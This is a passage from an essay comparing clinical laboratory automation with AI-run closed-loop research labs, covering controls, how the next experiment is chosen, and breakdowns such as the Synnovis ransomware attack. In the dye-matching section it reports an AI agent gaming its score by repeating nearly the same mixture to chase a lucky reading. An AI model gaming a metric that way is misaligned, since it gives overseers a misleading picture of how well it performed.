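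The argument over identification is harder to settle because both sides worked mainly from the same X-ray patterns. Diffraction shows how atoms are arranged but gives only indirect evidence of which elements they are. Xu and colleagues therefore call for an independent measurement by another method. A chemist could, for instance, measure the elements in individual grains. A mixture of two known compounds would then appear as two kinds of grain, even if its diffraction pattern resembled that of a single new compound.

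Some members of the A-Lab group later built software with a rule for such cases. *Dara* (Fei, McDermott and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that searches combinations of up to five known crystals and refines each promising combination against the measured pattern. When the researcher hopes to have made a single new solid, the program also tests whether the powder could be a mixture of familiar ones. If several explanations fit about equally well, it lists and ranks them, and leaves the choice to an expert or to a further measurement.

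This is equivalent to holding a result for human review. It would have sent many of the 2023 products to a reviewer, which would have lowered the share of automatic results and probably made the paper's correction unnecessary. Dara's list still depends on its databases, so a disordered compound missing from them cannot appear among the rival explanations.

### Google's wet-lab agent

Controls had a more visible effect on a project that Google Research announced on October 16, 2026, in *Grounding AI agents in biological reality*. *Aptamers as a sandbox for lab-in-the-loop agentic molecular discovery* (Cutts, Coller and colleagues, 2026) reports the project's main biological test, in which agents built on Google's Gemini models designed aptamers, short strands of DNA that fold up and bind to a protein. The targets were thrombin, a clotting enzyme with grooves where DNA binds naturally, and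 myoglobin, the protein that stores oxygen in muscle, which has no such groove.

In each of three rounds the agents proposed roughly 1,000 sequences, and the researchers ordered the DNA without editing individual sequences. People mixed the DNA with magnetic beads coated in the protein, washed away the loose strands and sequenced what remained. A sequence that became much more common on the beads than in the starting mixture had probably stuck to the protein or to the beads themselves, so the researchers also ran the same DNA over bare beads to tell which. The raw counts went back to the agents. Each round took about ten days and cost about $3 per sequence.

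In the first round, 10.2% of the new myoglobin designs counted as binders. About 60% of the designs in the first two rounds were G-quadruplexes, compact four-stranded folds that are common among published aptamers. The second round looked better than the first on the crudest measure. The share of all sequences at least twice as common on the myoglobin beads as in the starting mixture rose from 6.5% to 12.4%.

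The second round also included a counter-screen that compared each sequence's binding to different proteins. Of the 89 sequences that bound myoglobin, only 17 had been designed for it, and the other 72 had been designed for other proteins. G-quadruplexes designed for thrombin bound myoglobin twice as often as the myoglobin designs did. They carry a strong negative charge and stick to many surfaces, so the agents had mostly found nonspecific binders. After correction for the bare beads, the success rate among new myoglobin designs was 3.7%, lower than in the first round.

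The agent that analysed the counts worked out the cause without a hint from the researchers. The agents then cut plain G-quadruplexes from 20.4% of the myoglobin designs to 1.3% and moved most of the rest to other shapes. In the third round, 184 of the 549 new designs (33.5%) bound, and the share of binders specific to myoglobin recovered from 19.1% to 72.4%.

This troubleshooting was impressive and took a single round, but the final myoglobin figure of 33.5% still needs confirmation. It rests on the pooled assay alone, although a second operator who repeated the third round agreed on about 90% of the initial calls for myoglobin. The researchers made and tested eight of the thrombin sequences individually, but no myoglobin sequences. Six of the eight bound. The four strong binders all derived from aptamers that other groups had published, while the agents' wholly original designs bound weakly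 or not at all.

The agents did not release their own results either. They wrote analysis scripts to plan the next round, but the researchers calculated every published success rate separately, with one fixed procedure for all three rounds. The choice of procedure mattered because the correction that worked for myoglobin would have added false positives for thrombin. The analysing agent noticed this and chose a different filter.

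### Controls when the right answer is unknown

The aptamer study used several substitutes for a control sample, with uneven results. Published aptamers served as positive controls, since they should bind if the assay works. All four thrombin aptamers bound, but none of the four myoglobin aptamers did. Nor did any of the 24 published or literature-based sequences for HER2, a cancer-related protein added in the second round. The laboratory therefore had no working positive control for two of the three proteins. If the myoglobin designs had also failed, the team could not have known whether the designs or the assay was at fault.

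The team included 53 random sequences as negative controls, and none passed as a binder. However, zero out of 53 is compatible with a false-positive rate of up to about 5.5%, which is higher than the 3.7% success rate of the second myoglobin round. Random DNA also seldom folds into a G-quadruplex, so these sequences could not reveal the error that occurred. Control serum misses interfering antibodies in immunoassays for the same reason. A negative control is useful to the extent that it resembles the likely false positives, so the designs made for other proteins were much better controls because they had the same sticky shapes.

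Repeating a measurement does little to reveal a systematic error. *Semantic Representation for Agentic Self-Play in Automated Laboratories* (Delley, Coller and colleagues, 2026) describes VERID, the software through which Google's agents run a liquid-handling robot. VERID keeps a current model of every tip, plate and volume, and tests each set of commands on it before the robot moves. In one run it stopped an agent from lowering eight tips, spanning 72.0 mm, into a trough 71.2 mm long. Such checks catch impossible actions, much as instrument flags do, but miss wrong results that look plausible.

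In one dye measurement with eight pipette tips, the eighth tip read about 28% lower than the others, but it was the only correct one. Dye clinging to the inner walls of the other seven had added about 41% to each dose. The agent noticed that those seven had been used to stir the dye stock beforehand, so it repeated the run with tips 2 to 8 stirring and tip 1 left dry. The low reading moved to tip 1, which exposed the error in a single run. Repeating the original procedure would have given the same wrong result each time.

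The agent did less well in an earlier test, where dilutions that should have been twofold came out at only about 1.4- to 1.5-fold for three of the four dyes. The agent blamed poor mixing. A person watched the video and saw that the pipette tips were drawing dense dye from the bottom of the wells and sometimes pressing flat against the floor. Raising the tips by 1.5 mm and mixing better brought the dilutions to between 1.92- and 1.99-fold.

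VERID also offers the closest research equivalent of proficiency testing. One program mixes pairs of dyes in proportions hidden from the agent. The agent must work out each mixture from camera images, using a fixed supply of plates and tips, and a separate instrument measures sealed samples to score its answers. One agent's error score rose from 247 to 307 over four rounds, even as it gathered more data, because it was adding drops of concentrated dye that overloaded the camera. It never saw its score, but it found the fault from inconsistencies in its own measurements and wrote down limits for its successor. The successor's error score was 58 on a new set of mixtures. These experiments used food colouring and water, so they test handling and measurement more than biology. But blinded samples are cheap, and any automated laboratory could add some to its ordinary runs.

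Computer predictions did not work as a control. Cutts and colleagues tested 12 scores from structure-prediction and other programs on the third-round myoglobin sequences. Most did no better than chance, and none of the 25 sequences that the team had picked because one structure predictor gave them high confidence scores turned out to bind. Except in fields such as mathematics, where a program can check a proof, the checks have to come from laboratory experiments.

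### What automatic release would require

A closed-loop laboratory releases each result both to its own software and to people who will rely on it. Results used only by the software can contain more error, because a later round may correct it, as happened with myoglobin, but they still need controls. When Google's team trained a model on early results before correcting for the bare beads, the model learned to favour G-rich sequences and then did worse than guessing on later rounds.

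Results released to outsiders need to make narrower claims than laboratories usually announce. Software could check and release the statement "This sequence stuck to myoglobin beads far more than to bare beads or two other proteins" today, as it does a potassium result. Claiming a new myoglobin aptamer also requires a test of the single molecule, and claiming a new compound requires a literature search and a second kind of measurement. Xu and colleagues recommend counting experiments attempted, valid experiments and confirmed claims separately. Autonomous laboratories mostly advertise the number of experiments attempted, and the A-Lab's trouble came from presenting valid experiments as confirmed claims.

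The clinical rules carry over fairly directly to narrow research claims. The laboratory runs positive and negative controls in every batch and holds the whole batch if they fail. It sets the limits before it sees the data. Software fits both the dull explanation and the exciting one to the data, and holds the result if both fit. People review everything the software held and a sample of what it released, because otherwise nobody will find the errors that look normal.

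The laboratory then has to show how often its releases are wrong, which is harder for research laboratories than for clinical ones. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than one release in 100 is wrong, a laboratory must check about 300 releases and find no errors. An aptamer laboratory that tests 1,000 sequences every ten days could include that many known cases within a few rounds, if known cases exist for its protein. The A-Lab processed 2,455 samples in its first year and a half, so 300 checks would have used an eighth of its capacity and covered only one type of claim. A new type of material would need a fresh set of checks, because its diffraction patterns can be misread in different ways.

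Agents will make developing release rules much faster, since they can write rules in minutes and recheck every stored pattern when a new kind of error appears. The American laboratory that Krasowski and colleagues followed began by releasing 40% of its results automatically and held the rest for human review, and the reviewers' decisions helped improve the rules. Research laboratories can start the same way and publish the share of results they hold alongside their discoveries. Physical checks will limit how fast results can be released, because a person or machine still has to make the molecule or material again and measure it by another method, which takes at least another day for a furnace product.

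## Who or what chooses the next test

Hospitals leave the choice of the next test almost entirely to doctors, no matter how automated their laboratories are. In a closed-loop laboratory, software makes that choice, and many claims about automated science depend on how well it chooses.

### Reflex testing and the anaemia example

Reflex testing is the main case in which hospital laboratories let software order a test. The rules are usually simple. *Using Machine Learning to Develop Smart Reflex Testing Protocols* (McDermott, Dighe and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a laboratory that measures thyroid-stimulating hormone and, if the result calls for it, adds a test for thyroxine, a hormone the thyroid makes. Doctors can generally order the first test with or without the reflex, and a doctor who includes the reflex agrees to the second test before the first result exists.

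Anaemia needs a longer chain of tests. A patient has anaemia if their haemoglobin is low for their age and sex. According to *Comparison of diagnostic algorithms used in guidelines on nutritional anaemias in adults*, it affects up to a quarter of the population, and its causes include a lack of iron, vitamin B12 or folate, chronic disease, kidney failure and bleeding. The treatment depends on the cause, since iron tablets don't correct a B12 deficiency. A family doctor can order every related test at once, which wastes most of them, or order a blood count and call the patient back for further tests. With a reflex protocol, the laboratory takes one extra tube at the start and software works through the possible causes. Details vary, but a typical protocol runs like this.

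1. The software compares the haemoglobin with the limit for the patient's age and sex. If it is normal, the software stops.
2. If it is low, the software looks at the average size of the red cells, which the same blood count has already measured.
3. Small cells suggest a lack of iron, so the software adds ferritin, a protein that stores iron. A low ferritin all but proves iron deficiency.
4. Inflammation can raise ferritin and hide a lack of iron. If ferritin is normal or high, the software may add transferrin, the protein that carries iron in the blood.
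5. Large cells suggest a lack of B12 or folate, so the software adds those two tests.

*Decision support system through automatic algorithms and electronic request* (Rodriguez-Borja, Pozo-Giraldez and colleagues, 2021) describes a system of this kind at a hospital in Valencia that serves about 360,000 people. From July 2018, family doctors could tick a box for suspected anaemia, which activated more than 20 rules. They also had to type in the suspected diagnosis and main symptom. If the haemoglobin was normal, the report read "The patient is not anaemic. Further studies are not necessary." Otherwise the software attached one of at least 18 standard comments. Two pathologists reviewed the reports against the patients' records and could add tests.

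By the end of 2019 the doctors had ordered 1,994 of these studies, and 240 of them (12%) found anaemia. Iron deficiency accounted for 149 cases. The hospital's spending on five anaemia-related tests fell by 40%, from €501,487 to €300,765 over six months.

The reflex rules cannot explain most of that saving. Doctors used the suspected-anaemia box in only 0.9% of their requests, while the share of requests that included a total iron test fell from 26.7% to 12.2%. The new request form is a likelier cause. It had no tick-boxes for the five tests, so doctors had to search for each by name. Its follow-up package for known cases included ferritin but not iron or transferrin. Much of the benefit therefore probably came from steering doctors' choices, and only a little from automating them.

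### Why reflex loops stay short

A reflex protocol can only order tests that the laboratory can run on blood it already has. If iron deficiency suggests a bleeding ulcer, the next step is to look inside the stomach, which the software cannot do. The protocol also stops once it reaches a known diagnosis.

People also have to write the rules. McDermott and colleagues point out that almost every testing situation needs its own set, often developed in-house. In Valencia, the biochemistry and haematology laboratories agreed on the whole scheme before it started. They explained it to every family doctor by email and in meetings, and adopted several of the doctors' suggestions.

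Laboratories want this agreement in advance because unnecessary tests can do harm. The normal range for a test conventionally covers the middle 95% of healthy people, so a healthy person has a 5% chance of an abnormal result. With 20 independent tests, the chance of at least one abnormal result is 64% (1 − 0.95²⁰). Each false alarm can lead to more tests or unnecessary treatment, and a badly written rule would repeat the mistake for every patient it applied to.

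The laboratory's software also has less information about the patient than the doctor does. Rodriguez-Borja and colleagues recount that Laposata's group, which pioneered combining reflex tests with expert interpretation in 2000, doubted two years later that "intelligent" software could advise on test selection. The group thought the value of a test varied too much with the patient's situation.

McDermott and colleagues suggest that laboratories offer so few reflex tests partly because simple rules cannot capture such variation. They tested whether machine learning could handle more of it, using 288,427 blood counts from Massachusetts General Hospital, 12.2% of which had a ferritin test at the same time or within 30 days. Their model used the blood count and up to about two years of earlier results to predict which counts had a ferritin test. The most sensitive simple rule they tried, which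 flagged small red cells or a low volume of red cells, caught 51% of the ferritin orders and correctly excluded 63% of the counts without one. When set to catch the same share of orders, the model correctly excluded about 80%.

This is a moderate improvement, measured by agreement with doctors who are sometimes wrong. Pathologists therefore read the records of 40 patients for whom the model and the doctor had strongly disagreed. In many cases the model's prediction was closer to good practice, and in some the doctor's notes showed that they had meant to order ferritin but left it off the order. McDermott and colleagues still propose that a doctor authorise the possible second test when ordering the blood count.

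### How a closed loop scores its options

A closed-loop laboratory has to compare experiments that nobody has considered one by one. Li (2026), in *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research*, gives a general formula for doing so, which Li calls schematic. It adds up the gains an experiment offers in prediction, causal understanding, explanation, novelty and information, then subtracts its cost and risk. Combining the first four gains into a single "value" gives

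score = value + a × information − b × cost − c × risk.

The weights a, b and c express how much each term matters, and the people who build the system usually set them.

Suppose the software is looking for the mixture that makes the most protein. It uses the predicted yield as the value, and the uncertainty of that prediction as a rough measure of how informative the experiment would be. The weights are a = 1, b = 0.01 per dollar and c = 1.

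| Mixture | Predicted yield (g/L) | Uncertainty (g/L) | Cost | Chance of a failed run | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0 | 0.1 | $10 | 1% | 1.99 |
| B | 1.8 | 0.6 | $10 | 1% | 2.29 |
| C | 2.2 | 0.3 | $30 | 15% | 2.05 |

The software chooses B, which has the lowest predicted yield, because that prediction is the most uncertain. The robots make B and measure a yield of 1.5. The updated model predicts lower yields for mixtures similar to B, with less uncertainty. B's score drops to about 1.5, so the software chooses C next. If C's yield is high, the next proposals will mostly be similar mixtures.

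If *a* had been zero, the software would have started with A, the safe choice, and might never have learned anything about mixtures like B. The best value of *a* depends on how many runs remain, since there is little point in exploring on the last one.

If the aim is to find the right explanation, the software can directly calculate how much information an experiment should provide. Suppose four genes are equally likely to code for a certain enzyme. An experiment that should give one result for two of the genes and a different result for the other two always halves the list, which provides one bit of information. An experiment that tests one gene by itself leaves three candidates three times out of four, and provides 0.81 bits on average. An experiment that should give the same result for all four genes provides no information.

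Adam, the first of Ross King's robot scientists, used this second approach. According to King, it held competing hypotheses about yeast as logical statements, chose experiments that would tell them apart, and revised the probability of each hypothesis after every result. King (2024) reports that it discovered the function of "locally orphan" enzymes, whose genes nobody had identified in yeast. Its successor, Eve, screened compounds for early drug development and used each batch of results to choose the next compounds, which was closer to the search for a good mixture. King's group found through economic modelling that Eve's method was cheaper than testing the whole library.

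### A direct comparison on one robot

Bayesian optimisation is the usual way to apply such a score. It fits a statistical model that predicts a result, with an uncertainty, for every untried mixture, then picks the mixture with the largest expected improvement on the best result so far. A language-model agent can also choose the next mixture by reasoning about the results and writing its own analysis code.

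*A Physical Testbed for Self-Driving Laboratories* (Qin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared the two on the same equipment. The task was to mix red, yellow and blue food colouring with water to match how a target liquid absorbed light. A robot made and measured 48 mixtures per run, one about every four and a half minutes, without human help. The agent, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, received only unlabelled inputs and outputs, so it could not use prior knowledge of colour.

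Each method had one run at each of three targets. Bayesian optimisation matched the first target at the 21st mixture and the second at the 34th, but did not match the third. The agent matched all three, at the 10th, 23rd and 11th mixtures respectively.

The agent's lead is partly due to how the runs began. The Bayesian method started with 12 random mixtures, while the agent started with five planned ones, first equal parts and then each liquid alone. On the first two targets the agent finished 11 mixtures sooner, and the Bayesian method's longer opening could account for seven of those. The Bayesian method also used mostly default settings, and by the end of the second run it had come closer to the target than the agent.

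The agent's real advantage was being able to choose its own model. It fitted straight lines and curves that level off at high concentrations, which suit dyes well. An engineer could have built the same curves into the Bayesian method, but would first have had to work out that they were needed.

Late in each run, the agent concluded that the remaining error was only measurement noise. It then kept repeating nearly the same mixture to get a lucky reading that would improve its best score. Hospital laboratories have a similar bad habit of rerunning a failed control until it passes. The agent's scoring rule was at fault because it rewarded the best single reading. Scoring the average of several repeats would remove the incentive.

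### GPT-5 and protein made without cells

Qin and colleagues' agent had four liquids to work with. In *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, Smith, Wong and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT-5 a much larger problem, which was to find the recipe for cell-free protein synthesis that made protein most cheaply. This reaction makes protein in a tube from a DNA template and a lysate, which is the working contents of broken-open cells. It also needs many salts, sugars, amino acids and other ingredients.

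GPT-5 designed 384-well plates, each with 78 recipes in four copies. A program rejected any design that Ginkgo's robots could not carry out. The robots mixed and incubated the recipes in the remaining designs and measured how brightly the resulting fluorescent protein glowed. GPT-5 received the results for the next round. Over six rounds in six months, it designed 480 plates with 29,527 different recipes. The published total of more than 36,000 recipes includes other plates run for the project.

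The best recipe made protein for $422 a gram, 40% below the $698 benchmark that another group, Olsen and colleagues, had published in August 2025. The yield rose from 2.39 to 3.04 grams per litre. GPT-5's share of this saving is hard to determine. Lysate and DNA make up more than 90% of the benchmark's cost, and Ginkgo's robots put a fixed amount of each into every well, less than the benchmark used. The published figures imply that a litre of reaction became about $390 cheaper, with about $330 of this coming from the reduced lysate and DNA. GPT-5's contribution was to find recipes that made more protein despite these smaller amounts.

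Staff also helped with the yield. After the third round they switched to a different DNA design and improved the way they made the lysate. In the fourth round they gave GPT-5 a computer, internet access, more detailed data and the benchmark paper itself. Results then jumped, but nobody can say which change mattered most because so many happened at once. OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) emphasises the tools and the papers, but also says that improving protocols and handling reagents still required human oversight. Another weakness of the comparison is that the $698 comes from the other group's paper, not from a side-by-side run in Ginkgo's laboratory.

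The better evidence of GPT-5's judgement is in its notebook entries. Early on, it reported that copies of the same recipe gave results that varied by more than 40%. Staff changed several stock solutions that the machines dispensed inaccurately or that formed solids, and the typical variation fell to 17%. GPT-5 also repeatedly requested ingredients that were not on its list. Staff had it rank its requests and bought those they could find. Several ended up in the best recipes, including cheap building blocks of RNA that were central to the benchmark recipe. GPT-5 had requested these building blocks before it saw the benchmark paper. An expert might have suggested them from older literature, but an optimiser limited to fixed ingredients could not have.

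The project also tested whether a language model can pick out good experiments in advance. In the first three rounds, a second model acting as principal investigator ranked the designs. In the next two, the team chose at random from those that passed the automatic check. Results kept improving without the ranking, and the best recipes had come from both high-scoring and low-scoring designs. Smith and colleagues reached no firm conclusion, but a plausible-sounding rationale seems to be a poor guide to which recipe will work.

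### Hypotheses about yeast

The yeast project at Chalmers goes further than choosing recipes, because its software also produces the hypotheses. *Agentic AI integrated with scientific knowledge* reports that the project began with about 60,000 recorded facts about yeast, such as which mutants tolerate which chemicals. One program searched these for recurring patterns, and another linked the patterns to the levels of amino acids inside the mutants. Together they produced 1,933 hypotheses, nearly all of them testable in the same way. A typical one is that yeast with more glutamate will be less resistant to spermine, a compound that occurs naturally in cells.

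The system used the language model only after that. For each amino acid, the system took the hypothesis with the strongest statistical support, and GPT-4o drafted several experiments to test it. A second agent picked the best draft, a person checked it for safety, and a third agent turned it into instructions for the machines. Eve, the robot from the drug-screening project, then grew the yeast for 20 hours, and a mass spectrometer measured what the cells contained. People prepared the stock solutions, carried some plates between machines and moved files between computers that were not connected.

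The group evaluated nine hypotheses this way. Six showed a clear effect on growth, and three of those effects went in the predicted direction, the rate expected by chance. Only one hypothesis held at both steps. Yeast fed extra arginine accumulated it and then grew worse in the presence of caffeine. Nine hypotheses are too few to judge the system's predictions, but so far the predictions have been more useful for finding interactions worth studying than for forecasting their outcomes.

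One of the three came from the system's own follow-up. Glutamate had not affected yeast under formic acid as the system predicted, so the software looked for other substances in the cells that went with better growth. It chose aminoadipate, the highest-ranked one that the laboratory had in stock, and this partly rescued the yeast. The effect was modest, about 7% per millimole per litre, and is harder to interpret because formic acid and aminoadipate are each very toxic on their own. The ninth hypothesis needed no new experiment, because the software found that an earlier one had already used the relevant amino acid as a control. It reused the stored results, much as a hospital laboratory adds a test to a stored tube, and they did not support the hypothesis.

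The August 2024 version of GPT-4o struggled when a hypothesis combined several conditions, and it sometimes confused an increase with a decrease. Given its age, these mistakes are weak evidence about current models.

### Longer reflex rules or something new

All of these systems worked inside limits that people had set, so it is reasonable to see them as very long reflex rules.

| System | What people fixed | What software chose |
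|---|---|---|
| Valencia anaemia rules | Every rule and standard comment | Which rule applied |
| Dye matching | The target, the liquids and the total volume | The amounts |
| GPT-5 at Ginkgo | The goal, the protein, the procedure, and the amounts of lysate and DNA | The recipes, and which new ingredients to ask for |
| Chalmers yeast | The data, the form of the hypotheses and the stock of chemicals | The hypotheses, the experiments and a follow-up |

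People also set the direction and decide what to test next at the A-Lab, according to Scientific American. Zitnik expects scientists to keep choosing which experiments to pursue while AI tracks which results bear on which hypotheses.

But people approve a reflex rule differently from a closed loop. The Valencia specialists could read all of their 20 or so rules, whereas nobody could read every recipe open to GPT-5, since ten ingredients at five concentrations each give almost ten million. Ginkgo's staff instead approved the limits on the designs, in the form of a program that checked each one. This worked well, with a fundamental design flaw in only two of the 480 plates, including one where a unit error left nothing but two sugars in each well. A bad recipe in these experiments wastes some reagents, so the method remains untested where one wrong choice is dangerous.

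The opposing view is that agents that form hypotheses do something clinical laboratories never tried, so the clinical record cannot predict how well they will do it. A reflex protocol is limited to the diseases on its list. *AI for Biologists* (2026) describes several systems that form hypotheses. One of them, the Virtual Lab, designed nanobodies (small antibody fragments) by having one agent lead a team of others, each with its own scientific specialty. The AI co-scientist and Robin propose their own hypotheses.

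This view is mostly right about what agents will be able to do. Reflex testing stayed small partly because simple if-then rules cannot weigh the details of a case, and agents are not limited to such rules. The laboratory also had only one tube of blood and little of the patient's history, and a mistake could harm someone. A research agent can read a project's whole record and grow more yeast, and a wasted plate does little harm. The limits on the current systems were also partly chosen, since Smith and colleagues kept GPT-5 from writing the robots' protocols. The Ginkgo and Chalmers systems both made useful proposals when they could go beyond their starting list. The evidence is still thin, and Zitnik calls the loop from hypothesis to experiment and back "still often anecdotal".

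The history of clinical laboratories is more useful for predicting what happens when choosing tests becomes easy. Doctors who order too many tests get false alarms, and software that can produce thousands of hypotheses has the same problem on a larger scale. If the Chalmers group had tested all 1,933 hypotheses at the usual 5% threshold, about 97 would have looked positive even if every one were false. A loop that tests that many hypotheses needs a stricter threshold, or a second experiment for each one that passes the first.

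Doctors in Valencia ordered fewer iron tests once the tick-boxes were gone from the request form, and what a closed loop tests likewise depends on what someone has made available to it. GPT-5 proposed various enzymes that it predicted would lower the cost further, but most were not for sale, so the loop never tested those. An agent that could order custom-made enzymes could have tested them.

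## Breakdowns, maintenance and fallback

A closed loop can choose its next experiment only while its machines are running. Hospital laboratories also depend on their machines, and they can tolerate less delay because a patient may be waiting. A fault in a standalone analyser stops only the tests that run on it, but when a track connects the analysers, a fault in the track, the centrifuge or the control software can stop every test.

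### Availability

Availability is the share of the time that a machine is fit to work:

availability = time between failures ÷ (time between failures + repair time).

A machine that runs for 99 hours between failures and takes one hour to repair has an availability of 99%, so it is down for an average of about 14 minutes a day. If every tube must pass through ten such machines in a line, the line works only when all ten do. Its availability is 0.99 to the tenth power, or about 90%, so it is down for an average of about 2.3 hours a day.

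Real lines usually do better than this, because tubes can wait in a queue during a short stoppage and laboratories buy some machines in pairs. If two identical machines are each available 99% of the time, both are down only 0.01% of the time, or less than an hour a year. In the ten-machine line, giving eight of the machines a twin would raise availability from 90% to 98%, and the two without a twin would cause almost all the remaining downtime. *A Hybrid Qualitative–Quantitative FMEA Model for Risk Management in Clinical Laboratory Automation*, by Wei, Li and colleagues (2026), describes three lines at a hospital in Shenzhen. The largest has four immunoassay analysers and two chemistry analysers, but only one centrifuge and one transport module.

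This calculation assumes that the twins fail independently. Two analysers that depend on the same database will both stop if the database does.

### Twenty steps in a row

When a laboratory's track stops, it usually delays the blood tubes without ruining them, and staff can carry them to the analyser by hand. In a research procedure, a failed step often spoils the sample, so the useful measure of reliability is the chance that every step succeeds.

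If an experiment has 20 steps and each succeeds 99% of the time, the experiment succeeds about 82% of the time (0.99²⁰). At 95% per step, it succeeds only about 36% of the time. Getting ten successful experiments therefore takes about 12 attempts on average at 99% per step and about 28 at 95%. For 95% of experiments to succeed, each step must succeed about 99.7% of the time.

King writes that the components of science can already be automated and that "The problem is integration." He is mainly concerned with joining different kinds of reasoning to robots, but integration is also hard because failures add up across steps. A robot that works 19 times out of 20 may be good enough to demonstrate one step, but it will often fail somewhere in a long sequence.

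### Faults on hospital lines

The Shenzhen team studied faults on its three lines from July 2022 to June 2023. Hardware faults, such as a blocked track or a failed module, happened about once a week on each line, and software faults about once a quarter. The smallest line handled 121,000 samples that year and the largest 830,000, so the identical fault rates are probably rounded estimates. The team rated software faults as more serious for patients.

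The hospital then installed screens that show the state of every instrument, wrote an emergency plan for software failures and held regular drills. The largest line also got a tablet for remote control and a backup computer. In 2024 hardware faults on the smallest line fell to about one a month, but the other two lines still had one a week. Software faults became much rarer, at roughly one a year or fewer on each line.

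On the middle line, the risk score for hardware faults still fell from 60 to 20. The score multiplies ratings for severity, frequency and difficulty of detection, and only the detection rating had changed. Detecting a fault sooner shortens the stoppage, so the improvement may be real, but a manager who saw only the score might think the machines had become more reliable.

Wei and colleagues count faults but not the hours lost to them, which matter more for availability. A line that stops once a week for one hour is available 99.4% of the time. If each stoppage lasts eight hours, availability falls to 95%.

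Some measured availability figures are nearly useless because the tests were so short. *Overall equipment effectiveness, efficiency and slide review analysis of high-end hematology analyzers* (Rastogi, Nair and colleagues, 2022) reports 100% availability for four blood-count analysers, but each batch of 200 samples took only 103 to 149 minutes. A machine that broke down on average once in every 24 hours of running would complete a two-hour trial without a fault more than nine times in ten. One of the research groups belonged to Horiba, which makes one of the four analysers.

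### Upkeep, engineers and spare parts

Staff prevent faults by regularly cleaning or replacing the needles and tubing that touch samples, recalibrating the analysers, and checking the age and storage temperature of the reagents. They also have to test software updates before installing them. In Shenzhen, reagent problems fell from about four a year on each line to one after the hospital bought refrigerators that track temperatures and expiry dates.

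Many repairs need the manufacturer's engineer, so repair time depends partly on how quickly one arrives. *Automation and artificial intelligence in the clinical microbiology laboratory* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) notes that automated lines make a laboratory more dependent on its vendor for maintenance and software updates. The review also warns that downtime "concentrates risk", because a single failure can affect the whole workflow and the manual alternative may be slower or no longer exist.

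Parts can take longer to arrive than engineers. *Cost challenges for laboratory medicine automation in Africa* (Tanyanyiwa, 2010) describes how wealthier countries donated refurbished analysers after buying newer models. Manufacturers were by then making fewer parts for the old ones, so repairs could take weeks, and laboratories suspended testing while they waited.

A hospital can shorten the wait for repairs by studying its own breakdowns. *Linear accelerator (linac) downtime analysis assisted with a Large Language Model (LLM)*, from November 2025, describes a hospital that did this for its radiotherapy machines, which pose much the same problem. Its records showed that the parts that shape the radiation beam failed often, so it kept nearly all of them in stock. This helped it avoid treatment delays when suppliers ran short during the pandemic. Most research groups have neither the failure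 records nor the budget to do the same.

### Working without the track

Hospital laboratories plan for track failures. When the track fails, staff usually sort, spin and open the tubes by hand and load them straight into the analysers, which must still accept tubes loaded this way. A laboratory may also keep a spare analyser, use small bedside devices for the most urgent tests, or send samples to a neighbouring hospital. All of this takes staff, but laboratories often buy a track to employ fewer people, and those who remain may be out of practice at manual work.

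Some laboratories get that practice every day. *Urgent samples in clinical laboratories*, a March 2026 paper on scheduling centrifuges, explains that most tracks have only two priority levels, urgent and routine. If a hospital adds a third for life-threatening cases, staff take those tubes through every step by hand. The paper proposes a way to handle them on the track, which would free staff and remove a source of mistakes. Staff would also lose their daily practice with the fallback, so a laboratory that adopted the method would need to schedule drills.

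A laboratory can work around a broken track more easily than the loss of its software. *Continuity of Operations in Newborn Screening* describes incidents at American state laboratories that test dried blood spots from newborn babies. When laboratories in Tennessee and South Carolina lost their network connections, staff could not register specimens, enter the babies' details or create the lists of tests for the instruments, so they could not run any tests. The laboratories planned to write an offline procedure and rehearse it every year.

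The international standard for medical laboratories requires a written plan for such failures. According to *Management of post-analytical processes in the clinical laboratory according to ISO 15189:2012*, the plan can include paper requests, manual programming of each analyser and results printed directly from the instruments. Afterwards, staff enter everything into the database and check that no request is missing. These measures work for an afternoon, but an attack in London caused an outage that lasted for months.

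### Synnovis

Synnovis runs laboratory testing for much of south-east London. It is a partnership between the testing company SYNLAB and two large hospital trusts, Guy's and St Thomas', and King's College Hospital. On 3 June 2024 criminals attacked it with ransomware. According to SYNLAB's *Cyber Attack Update* of 1 July 2024, the attack affected almost all of Synnovis's computer systems. The analysers could no longer identify incoming samples, and the laboratories could not transmit results electronically.

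Staff went back to paper, and capacity collapsed. NHS England's *Weekly Data* (2024) follows the recovery.

| Week after the attack | Testing capacity, share of normal | Planned operations and procedures postponed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 814 |
| 2 | 30% | 383 |
| 4 | 54% | 136 |
| 6 | 54% | 71 |
| 8 | 67% | 52 |
| 10 | 85% | 13 |
| 11 | 100% | 3 |

The first row gives a rough idea of how little of a modern laboratory's output people can replace by hand at short notice. Half of that 10% went to the two hospital trusts, and family doctors shared the rest with everyone else. To recover, Synnovis depended on clinical and computer staff whom SYNLAB brought in from its other British laboratories and from 12 other countries, and on other laboratories that took over some of the urgent tests for family doctors. By 25 July, according to a second SYNLAB update, Synnovis was rebuilding more than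 60 interconnected systems while largely manual stopgaps kept the service going.

Emergency departments stayed open throughout. By late September, the two trusts had postponed 10,152 outpatient appointments and 1,710 planned procedures, according to unvalidated figures in NHS England's *Update on cyber incident* (2024). The weekly reports show that about 190 donated organs in total went to other trusts. Blood transfusion systems were still out of service 16 weeks after the attack. In June 2025 health officials confirmed that 170 patients had suffered harm, and The Independent reported that an investigation into a death at King's College Hospital had found that a long wait for a blood test was a contributing factor.

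The weekly shortfalls add up to about four and a half weeks of normal testing. One such attack every ten years would reduce average availability by less than one percentage point, about as much as a machine stopping for 13 minutes a day, which nobody outside the laboratory would notice. Average availability is therefore a poor guide to the worst case. Spare analysers would not have helped, because they would have depended on the same systems. Synnovis needed people, laboratories and software that the attack had not reached.

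### A research laboratory with one method

Research laboratories seldom publish their downtime, but one in Cambridge, England, kept a useful record. *Development and validation of a robust automated analysis* (Wang et al., 2013) describes how the laboratory measured fatty acids in blood plasma for a study of diet and diabetes with about 28,000 samples. The method extracts the fats, isolates one class of them, converts its fatty acids into a form that evaporates easily, and separates them in a gas chromatograph. The laboratory built three identical systems, each with two robots and a chromatograph.

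In earlier projects, a team of two had analysed 300 to 350 samples a month by hand. The automated laboratory averaged about 1,200 with at least four people, so total output rose about fourfold and output per person roughly doubled. The staff received the samples, ran and maintained the robots, and checked the results by eye. Downtime stayed under 10%, but only with constant preventive maintenance, and spare parts for the robots were a significant part of the cost. When a run failed, the staff could nearly always recover the sample, find the cause and run it again.

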